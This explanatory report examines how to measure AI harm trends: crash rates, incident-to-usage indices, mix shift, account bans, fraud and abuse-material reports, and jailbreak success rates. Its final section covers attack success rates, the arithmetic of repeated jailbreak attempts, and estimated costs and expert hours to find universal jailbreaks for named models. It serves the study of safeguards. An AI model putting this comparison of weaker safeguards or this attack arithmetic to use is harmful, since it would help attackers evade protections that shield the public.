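An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, the study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, while Waymo's own data through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both Austin results may be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo had driven fewer than 11 million miles in the city even by the end of 2025.

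Waymo's rates also apply only to the places where it drives. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars stay on city roads the company has already mapped. A fleet on icy country roads would need its own figures.

### Dividing an incident index by a usage index

Road safety can be measured in deaths per mile driven, but general-purpose AI has no unit of use as convenient as the mile. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure from public data for 2023 to 2025. They set each data series to 1 in 2023, so that only its growth mattered, and then averaged the series into an index of incidents and an index of use.

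| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation, complaints from users, and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Tokens processed, across several companies |
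| | Business spending on access to models |

Business spending gets double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. The figures for users, messages and tokens came from the research group Epoch AI, and the spending figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, even though the total number of incidents rose.

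Trout and colleagues then tested whether the result depended on any particular series. They recalculated the ratio leaving out each of the nine series in turn, and it still fell by between 69% and 89%. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. It rose sharply only when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own disclosures. They attributed this rise largely to missing data, since the companies had published very little for 2023.

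These tests are useful, but they can't detect an error that affects most of the series at once, the obvious one being a falling reporting rate. Use grew about five times as much as recorded incidents. If the share of incidents that were recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, harm per use would not have improved.

A drop that large is plausible for the AI Incident Database. Its count of generative AI incidents roughly doubled over the period, while business spending on models grew 25-fold. If incidents had grown as fast as spending, the database's small group of editors would have had to process 25 times as many reports, which they almost certainly could not have done. Because the count depends on the editors' time, dividing it by a fast-growing measure of use will produce a falling ratio whether or not AI is getting safer.

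Trout and colleagues are frank about such problems. They call the incident index the weaker of the two and say that it mixes "fundamentally different signals":

- The AI Incident Database covers harms and near misses that reached the press. Publicity inflates the count, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting matters far more.
- Account bans and removals include harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when a company invests in detection.
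- Lawsuits are allegations, and their number depends partly on how keen lawyers are to bring them.

The index also gives no extra weight to severe harm. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

One comparison in the report avoids some of these faults because both data series come from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. The comparison covers a single year, and better detection may have hidden a larger improvement, but this best-matched pair of series shows by far the smallest decline in the report.

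We can be fairly confident that AI use has grown faster than the number of recorded failures. It is much harder to say whether harm per use fell by 80%, by 10% or not at all.

### When every part improves and the whole gets worse

A single rate for all AI can also mislead because the ways people use AI are changing. In 1983 a US government commission warned that schools were in decline, partly because average scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, had dropped. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later found that scores had risen slightly among students at the top, middle and bottom of their classes. The average had fallen because more of the weaker students were taking the exam.

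Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, an extreme case of mix shift. *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (Jardine, 2017) recounts the story and uses simulations to test whether the same thing could happen in cybersecurity. The simulations divided everything a hacker could attack into careful users, naive users and internet-connected devices such as cameras. Jardine gave each group a different chance of being hacked and made all three slightly safer over time. The size of each group followed estimates of the internet's real growth, in which devices increased 17-fold between 2008 and 2017 while careful users increased by a third.

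The averages over 1,000 runs were:

| Group | Share hacked per quarter, 1990–1996 | Share hacked per quarter, 2011–2017 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 44% | 35% | Down 9 |
| Naive users | 59% | 50% | Down 9 |
| Devices | 67% (2004–2010) | 65% | Down 2 |
| All together | 45% | 61% | Up 16 |

Jardine repeated the exercise with a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few quarters are far worse than the rest. Each group again became safer, but the overall figure worsened by 21.3 points.

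The simulations use invented hacking rates, so they show that cybersecurity could have been improving, not that it was. The paradox requires groups that differ in risk, with the riskiest growing fastest. AI could easily meet those conditions. Agents can be riskier than chatbots because they can act on a mistake before anyone sees it, instead of only giving somebody a wrong answer, and businesses are giving agents more and more work.

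In an invented example, people use AI for chat and for agent tasks, and developers make both 20% safer in a year:

| | Year 1: tasks | Harms per million | Harms | Year 2: tasks | Harms per million | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90 million | 5 | 450 | 150 million | 4 | 600 |
| Agents | 10 million | 50 | 500 | 150 million | 40 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 9.5 | 950 | 300 million | 22 | 6,600 |

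The overall rate more than doubles, from 9.5 to 22 harms per million tasks, because agents go from a tenth of all tasks to half. Someone who saw only this increase would think developers had become careless, even though the separate rates, seen alone, would suggest that everything was going well.

One can separate the causes by asking what the overall rate would have been in the second year if agents had still done a tenth of the tasks. The answer is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40, or 7.6 per million. Better products therefore cut the rate from 9.5 to 7.6, and the shift towards agents raised it from 7.6 to 22. Together with the growth in use, this accounts for the whole increase in harm:

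3 (more use) × 0.8 (safer products) × 2.9 (riskier mix) ≈ 6.9 times as many harms

Jardine worries that governments will overreact when the total worsens even though every part is improving. They would be wrong to conclude that the products had become worse, but the additional 5,650 harms in the example are real, and the improvement in agents as a category doesn't help the people who suffer them. The breakdown is most useful for deciding what to do. In this example, a government would reduce harm more by slowing the move to agents, or by making agents much safer, than by further improving chat.

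Waymo's data are detailed enough to check for mix shift. Between the December and June updates, Los Angeles grew from 22% to 26% of Waymo's miles in its original four cities, while Phoenix fell from 40% to 35%. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate of the four, and Phoenix is one of the safer cities. If the rate in each city had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the combined rate by about 2%. The combined rate fell by about 6%, so mix shift made the improvement look slightly smaller than it was.

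No public data allow the same check for AI in general. Developers would have to report chat and agent tasks separately, along with the harms from each. Even that might not be enough, since an agent that sorts photographs and one that manages a company's database differ in risk as much as chat and agents do. Splitting the data further helps only when the groups differ in risk and are growing at different speeds.

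### Four combinations of harm and use

Because neither total harm nor harm per use is enough alone, Mengesha and colleagues propose looking at both whether use is growing and whether harm per use is growing. The combinations give four trajectories. The table uses their figures for driverless cars and the invented figures for chat and agents. The two remaining examples are also invented.

| Trajectory | Example | Use | Harm per million | Total harm |
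|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating: both rise | Chat and agents together | 100 million to 300 million tasks | 9.5 to 22 | 950 to 6,600 |
| Mitigating: use rises, harm per use falls | Driverless cars in the US, 2024 to 2025 | 57 million to 187 million miles | 9.4 to 5.4 | 537 to 1,021 |
| Concentrating: use falls, harm per use rises | A companion chatbot that keeps only its most dependent users | 10 million to 4 million users | 10 to 15 | 100 to 60 |
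| Receding: both fall | An old image generator that adds filters as people leave it | 10 million to 5 million users | 10 to 4 | 100 to 20 |

Each trajectory calls for a different response. Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent action for an escalating harm and continued monitoring for a mitigating one. When a harm is concentrating, the people who remain exposed need targeted protection. A receding harm may need no new response, but if the image generator's users have moved to a competitor with no filters, total harm across both systems could be rising.

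The trajectory names can be misleading. Driverless cars are labeled "mitigating" even though the number of incidents nearly doubled, and the companion chatbot example is labeled "concentrating" even though total harm fell by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues advise reading each label alongside the actual numbers. The labels also depend on how one groups the data. In the invented example, chat and agents are each mitigating, but together they are escalating.

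Mengesha and colleagues estimate the probability of each label rather than choosing one. They give every estimate a range of error and draw thousands of random values from those ranges. They then adjust the results for how often the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. For driverless cars, they assumed that the incident counts were accurate to within about 10%, but that the mileage could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. This gave a 91% probability of "mitigating". The probability for chatbots and self-harm was lower, at 59%, because they allowed for larger errors in the harm estimates.

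The mileage needed such a wide range because few companies publish theirs. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 total by scaling up Waymo's miles, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and averaging the results. Using only one of these shares would give about 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles, both below the previous year's 9.4. The incident counts may be less consistent than the assumed 10% suggests, because an amendment to the federal reporting rules took effect in June 2025, halfway through the second year (Waymo, 2025).

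The method works best for accidents. For deliberate attacks, Mengesha and colleagues often had to use a fifth label, "unclassifiable". They tried to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, using breach data from Verizon. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large companies probably came from a change in who supplied the data. The number of attacks was even harder to estimate, because attackers do not report their attacks and companies seldom report the ones that fail.

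Investment scams that use deepfakes present the same difficulty. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by half from 2024 to 2025, while the number of American adults online hardly changed, so the harm per potential victim grew. But if attempts rose by more than half, each attempt became less likely to succeed, perhaps because people were learning to recognise the scams. Mengesha and colleagues think this is more likely than not, but they had no reliable count of attempts. The companies whose tools the criminals use can see some of them.

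## Reading account bans and crime statistics

The number of accounts AI companies ban and the number of frauds police record can each rise while misuse falls. AI companies see some misuse as it happens, and victims report some of it afterwards. A company's count of banned accounts includes people who never managed to hurt anyone, while a police count of fraud includes victims of scammers whom no AI company noticed.

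### What the companies count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
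| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's stated reasons for banning accounts have widened. Its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which cover the first two periods, mention only breaches of the company's Usage Policy. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The stated reasons would now cover a programmer in China who does ordinary work with Claude through a reseller.

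But the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million. Anthropic may have enforced the added rules more strictly in 2026, but outsiders can't check this because the company doesn't break down the total by reason.

Anthropic also published case studies of serious misuse in March, August and November 2025, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so counting them would measure how many cases Anthropic chose to write about.

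OpenAI's threat reports count networks of accounts instead of single accounts. The company disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The June 2025 edition of that report had ten cases. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described one operation. A plot of cases per report would show a steep fall, but only because OpenAI switched from long collections to short reports on one theme.

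OpenAI also reports to European regulators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These reports cover accounts OpenAI closes for content that breaks the law or OpenAI's policies, and its *Transparency Report 2025* covers that calendar year. ChatGPT must meet the act's strictest requirements by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

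Companies also close accounts for reasons other than content. On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users, some of whom paid $200 a month, complained that OpenAI had banned them without warning. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI did not give a reason or say how many accounts it had banned. OpenAI's general list of possible reasons includes sharing an account and failing to complete an identity check, neither of which necessarily harms anyone.

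Adding up different companies' reports would count some operations twice. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had taken over hotel guest Wi-Fi systems to infect visitors' devices. Microsoft had already reported the same technique in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Google has its own tracker of attempts to copy AI models, a kind of misuse that Anthropic's report also covers.

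### More bans, more or less misuse

If each attempt at misuse comes from a separate account, and a company bans only guilty users, then:

Bans = attempts × share detected

In an invented example, a company catches 20% of 1,000 attempts in the first year and bans 200 accounts. The next year it bans 400.

| | Attempts | Share detected | Bans | Attempts not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
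| Year 2, if attempts doubled | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Year 2, if detection improved | 800 | 50% | 400 | 400 |

The attempts that nobody catches are the ones most likely to end in harm. They either doubled or halved, and the number of bans is 400 in both cases. Someone who knew the share detected, d, could work out the rest:

Attempts not caught = bans × (1 − d) ÷ d

The equation limits how much of the increase better detection can explain. No company can catch more than 100% of offending accounts, so for detection alone to multiply bans by nearly eight, Anthropic must have been catching less than about 13% of them in late 2025. If it was already catching a fifth, something else must also have changed.

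One candidate is the number of accounts per offender. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. Some customers are AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

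When offenders replace their accounts, better detection can increase the number of attempts as well as the share caught. Suppose a scammer needs one working account all year. If a company takes a month to find each account, it will ban the scammer 12 times. If it takes a week, it will ban the same person 52 times, and its statistics will show a fourfold increase in misuse.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has described directly explain little of the 11.4 million. The account numbers it gives for them add up to roughly 36,000, or about 0.3%. Resellers with other customers could explain far more, but Anthropic has published no figure for them.

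Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic overturned 3% of appealed bans in late 2025 and 11% in early 2026 (assuming each period's reversals came from that period's appeals). If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, the company shut out about 1.2 million innocent users. The true number is probably lower than that, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but higher than the confirmed 42,000, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal.

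### A closer look at 832 hackers

A company can avoid some of these problems by studying who it bans instead of counting bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

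A share is more informative than a total here. If Anthropic had become twice as good at catching every kind of hacker, the total would have doubled and the share would have stayed the same. The share would rise only if hackers had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become better at catching the dangerous ones in particular. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

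They also point to a change in what hackers asked for. Requests for help listing the accounts on a network, which usually means the hacker has already broken in, became 8.9% more common, while requests for help developing tools such as malware became 12% less common. This fits their view that hackers are handing over more of the live attack to AI, though better detection of live attacks would produce the same pattern.

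Guru and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the number of hackers using AI is growing. They selected the 832 accounts from a larger group because those accounts had enough detail to classify, and a sample chosen this way can't show how large the whole group is. Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the techniques that high-scoring users favour. This change is sensible, but it will probably raise next year's share of high-scoring users even if hackers behave as before.

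### What a company would have to publish

To turn a ban count into evidence about misuse, a company would need to publish several other figures with it.

| Figure | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Share of planted cases caught, by type of misuse | Whether detection improved |
| Reasons for bans | Whether the growth is in fraud and hacking or in broken sign-up rules |
| Operations as well as accounts | How many people or groups are behind the bans |
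| Accounts opened and in use | Whether misuse grew faster than ordinary use |
| Errors in a random sample of bans | How many innocent users lost access |
| Cases that outsiders reported first | What the company's own monitoring missed |

Planted cases are the most important because they measure the detection rate, which is missing from ban counts. Testers would open, say, 500 accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse without telling the staff who run the detectors. If the company banned 100 of these accounts one year and 250 the next, its detection rate would have risen from 20% to 50%. If bans of real users doubled over the same period, that would suggest that attempted misuse had fallen by a fifth.

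*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small outside test of this kind by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of the 20 reports. Planted cases like these are useful because the tester knows exactly how many were sent. However, the test measured how OpenAI handles complaints, not how well it detects misuse, and with only 20 reports the true response rate could have been as high as about 25%.

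Planted cases will overstate detection if real offenders hide better than testers do. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners, so a tester who opened an ordinary account would have been much easier to find.

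Tips from outsiders provide a second estimate of the share of operations a company catches. OpenAI, for example, began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp. If outsiders told a company about 50 operations in a year and its monitors had already flagged 20 of them, the company was catching about 40% of the operations that outsiders could see. As with the incident databases, the estimate is unreliable if both sides tend to notice the same cases.

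A company that improves its detectors could also run the new ones on old records, as Anthropic did when it searched past test transcripts for break-ins. This would give it comparable figures for both years. Trout and colleagues note that over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers, so an agreement among those three on what to publish would cover most of the market. It might cover much less of the misuse, since people they ban have a reason to switch to other providers.

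### Where banned users go

A ban prevents harm only to the extent that the user does less harm afterwards. Suppose a company bans 400 users who would each have caused $1,000 of harm. If 150 give up and 250 carry on as before with another provider, the bans prevent $150,000 of harm, not $400,000. If the other provider's safeguards are so weak that those 250 users do twice as much harm, the total rises from $400,000 to $500,000. The first company's figures would look good in both cases because they leave out harm done through other providers.

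Anthropic has seen several forms of displacement. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from their victims and switched their own attacks to those keys. The harm from such an attack would appear under an innocent customer's name.

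The clearest case of users choosing weaker safeguards involves Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, a model with strong protections, and eventually gave up. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in presenting it as a threat, but the account is also unflattering to Anthropic, since Claude Opus 4.6 is its own model.

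Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or the similar Mythos models. Their safeguards may have stopped criminals from causing harm, or criminals may have switched to older models that were good enough. Overall harm would be lower in the first case but might be about the same in the second. Detectors may also have missed some misuse of the newer models.

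Many offenders who lose access to one AI model could easily find a replacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic banned a network of fake dating apps that had used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for handling images. Each company could count that network as its own takedown while removing only part of what the network relied on.

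Providers could measure displacement by comparing the web domains, payment details and malware of the operations they ban. If 30 of 100 banned operations turned up at another provider within a month, at least 30% would have moved. The comparison is feasible because companies already share such information for their investigations. However, it would miss anyone who had moved to a model on their own computer.

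### Fraud reports that mention AI

Victims' reports should avoid the problem of displacement, because victims can report their losses whichever model the thief used. Fraud agencies in the United States and Britain collect such reports. But AI fraud can be separated from other fraud only if somebody recognises that AI was involved, and the criminals try to prevent this. The operators of the fake dating apps tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. A victim who never became suspicious would report an ordinary romance scam.

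The number of reports with an AI label therefore depends on a detection rate, just as the number of bans does. Suppose 10,000 victims of AI scams complain, and 30% of them notice the AI. The agency records 3,000 AI complaints. The next year 15,000 victims complain, but the fakes are better and only 20% notice. The agency again records 3,000, although 50% more victims complained. The count can also be too high, since people who have read about voice cloning may blame AI when the caller was a good actor.

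Breaking fraud statistics down by category does not help much in identifying scams that used AI. The FBI's figures for investment fraud, for example, cover scams with and without AI. Complaints from the Cambodian operation's victims would also be spread across several categories, because it ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police.

News reports are no better a guide to the trend. In Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, the largest group of new entries was scams and consumer fraud using fake video, images or audio. This group made up 22 of the 109 new entries, but at least nine of the 22 were about incidents that happened before 2026.

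Totals of money lost also leave out some of the harm. In one of the 22 cases, a fake Elton John reportedly persuaded a man in Ohio to authorise $20,000 in charges, a loss that a fraud agency could record. In another, a London hospital trust warned of fake videos in which its doctors appeared to recommend weight-loss patches. A viewer who bought the patches might lose little money but put off seeing a doctor.

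A fraud agency could measure the trend better by investigating a random sample of complaints each year, perhaps 500, and using messages, recordings and seized equipment to decide whether AI was involved. If the investigators used the same standard each year, the result would depend much less on what victims noticed.

### Reports of child abuse material

American technology companies send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The number of reports Anthropic sends has risen even faster than the number of accounts it bans.

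| Period | Anthropic's figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content |
| January to June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content |
| July to December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content |
| January to June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports |

The unit changed in 2026, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Anthropic had also changed its methods. It originally described only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it also mentioned software that can recognise new material.

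The new software explains little of the increase. It produced 2,018 of the reports in early 2026, while hash matching produced 12,614, about 20 times the total number of pieces a year earlier. More people may have uploaded such images, or Anthropic may have checked more of its traffic.

Most of these reports are also not evidence that AI is generating abuse material. A hash match means that somebody had catalogued the image before a user uploaded it to Claude, but it doesn't show whether a camera or an AI system produced the image. A headline about "AI-related" reports could easily combine uploads of existing images with the generation of new ones. Generating new images adds to the abuse material in the world, while if people upload existing images to a chatbot, its owner may help the police find the uploaders.

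One company can dominate the total. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, which is 89% of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic. The number depends partly on how a company files its reports. OpenAI explained in its report for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that it counts follow-up reports too. If OpenAI halved its count by merging reports, the combined total would fall by 45% without any change in what users did.

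When the national total jumps, readers should recalculate it without the largest contributor. Suppose reports rise from 100,000 to 500,000 in a year, and 390,000 of the new total come from one company that has just started scanning its files. The other companies' reports rose by only 10%, from 100,000 to 110,000. The new reports may still help the police rescue children, but they would be poor evidence of a fivefold increase in abuse.

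The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counts reports of material that is itself AI-generated, which is closer to the harm in question. It recorded more than 8,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The rise is much smaller than one might expect from Anthropic's figures, but it could be understated if AI images are becoming harder to tell from photographs.

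### How much of the harm AI adds

Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would include some that offenders would have committed without it. Anthropic calls the harm that AI adds "uplift" and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth.

AI may contribute very little to a severe operation. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America and rated the campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content, so they might have run much the same campaign without ChatGPT.

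OpenAI has found other cases where AI made little apparent difference. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that AI-generated posts attracted attention mainly because they came from already popular accounts, and that a dating scam seems to have relied heavily on targeted advertisements. CyberScoop quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that banned users were adding AI to "their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI".

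In other cases AI contributed much more. Anthropic describes how a ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Criminals stole data this way before AI, but this affiliate would probably have needed more people or more time to take as much. On the fake dating apps, AI kept up conversations as thousands of different people, which would otherwise have required a very large staff.

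Comparing AI-labelled losses with all losses does not show how much AI added to the total. Suppose a country's fraud losses rise from $1 billion to $1.05 billion while losses labelled as AI rise from $50 million to $200 million, so losses without the label fall by $100 million. Perhaps criminals used AI for scams they would have run anyway, in which case AI added little. Or perhaps banks had become better at stopping fraud, and without AI the total would have fallen to $900 million. AI would then have added $150 million, three times the rise in the total.

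Bans could provide better evidence if companies and the police combined their records. When a company bans a scam operation, it often knows the web addresses and phone numbers that the scammers use. The police could count the complaints that mention those addresses and numbers in the months before and after the ban, and compare the change with the change for similar operations that kept their access to AI. A large relative fall in complaints would suggest that AI had been helping the scammers a lot, provided they had not switched to new addresses and numbers. If complaints continued at the same rate, either AI had contributed little or the scammers had found another model.

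## Tracking how often attacks succeed

A count of banned accounts leaves out the attempts that nobody caught. Red teamers, who attack a model to test it, know how many attempts they made, so they can work out what share were jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got past the model's safeguards. This attack success rate is the closest available measure of m, the chance that safeguards miss an attack, in the formula for aggregate risk.

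The best-protected models became much harder to break in 2025 and 2026. It is far less clear whether attacks on AI as a whole became less likely to succeed, because many people use models with weaker safeguards and attackers can choose which model to target.

### What a success rate measures

A success rate means little without the conditions of the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Some published comparisons of attacks make a similar mistake. In one, researchers reported that their new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%, but they scored the new attack on the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request and the older one on a single answer.

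The choice of requests also matters, because a model can do badly on a test by answering harmless questions. One set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests on political activities and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

Testers often use another AI model to judge whether each attack worked, and the judge makes mistakes:

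Measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two models actually succeed half the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each model could report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because t and f differ between the models.

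These errors matter more as safeguards improve. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 2.9%, most of it false alarms. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate will fall only to 2.4%.

Results also depend on whether the tester sends one message or holds a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two for 15 models, and the success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. A developer that switched from one kind of test to the other could report a large change in safety without changing its model.

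### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A tenfold cut in the success rate is useful because it makes a determined attacker work about ten times as long, but it doesn't stop them.

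Real attempts are not fully independent. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is also 1%, but repeating a failed request achieves nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues tested where real models fall between these extremes by running versions of Llama 2, an old model from Meta, under 49 settings. Under most settings, about a fifth of single attempts succeeded. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied much more, so two systems with the same success rate can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts.

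Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. They got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless anyway, but repetition may explain much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

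Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a separate 2% chance of getting the attacker banned. The chance that success comes first is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or a third, no matter how many times the attacker is willing to try. But an attacker who can replace a banned account twice has a 70% chance of succeeding. A success rate measured without bans leaves out this part of a provider's defences.

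### Expert hours and success rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers publish test results for each new model in a document called a system card, but these results are hard to combine into a series over time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that developers describe their safeguards in their own terms and usually compare a model only with its predecessor. A model can also look robust in its system card because the developer has protected it well against a few kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute describes how users then quickly post harmful output of another kind.

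The UK AI Security Institute has tested many developers' models. By December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. Recording only whether a system could be broken would therefore have shown no progress, so the institute measured how long its experts took. According to the report, they needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another released six months later.

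This fortyfold increase is the best evidence that safeguards have improved, but it comes from only two systems. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The experts could use an already public weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack against the second. The institute measured whether the models complied but did not establish that a novice could have used the answers.

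Progress was much slower elsewhere. The institute usually found it easier to get other kinds of harmful request past the safeguards, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model also varied between providers, at about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others.

Using results from a public contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences. There is therefore little reason to expect attack success rates to fall just because models become more capable.

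FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In July 2026 it reported testing four leading models under identical conditions with software that generated several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
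|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The estimates assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. The estimates also cover only the cost of finding a jailbreak. Once someone shares it, the next attacker may pay almost nothing to use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah objected that the test did not comprehensively assess Gemini, since some jailbreaks are more severe than others.

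Testing four models once does not show a trend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, says that FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and to revise the test periodically. Results from before and after each revision will not be comparable unless FAR.AI runs the old and new versions side by side for a while.

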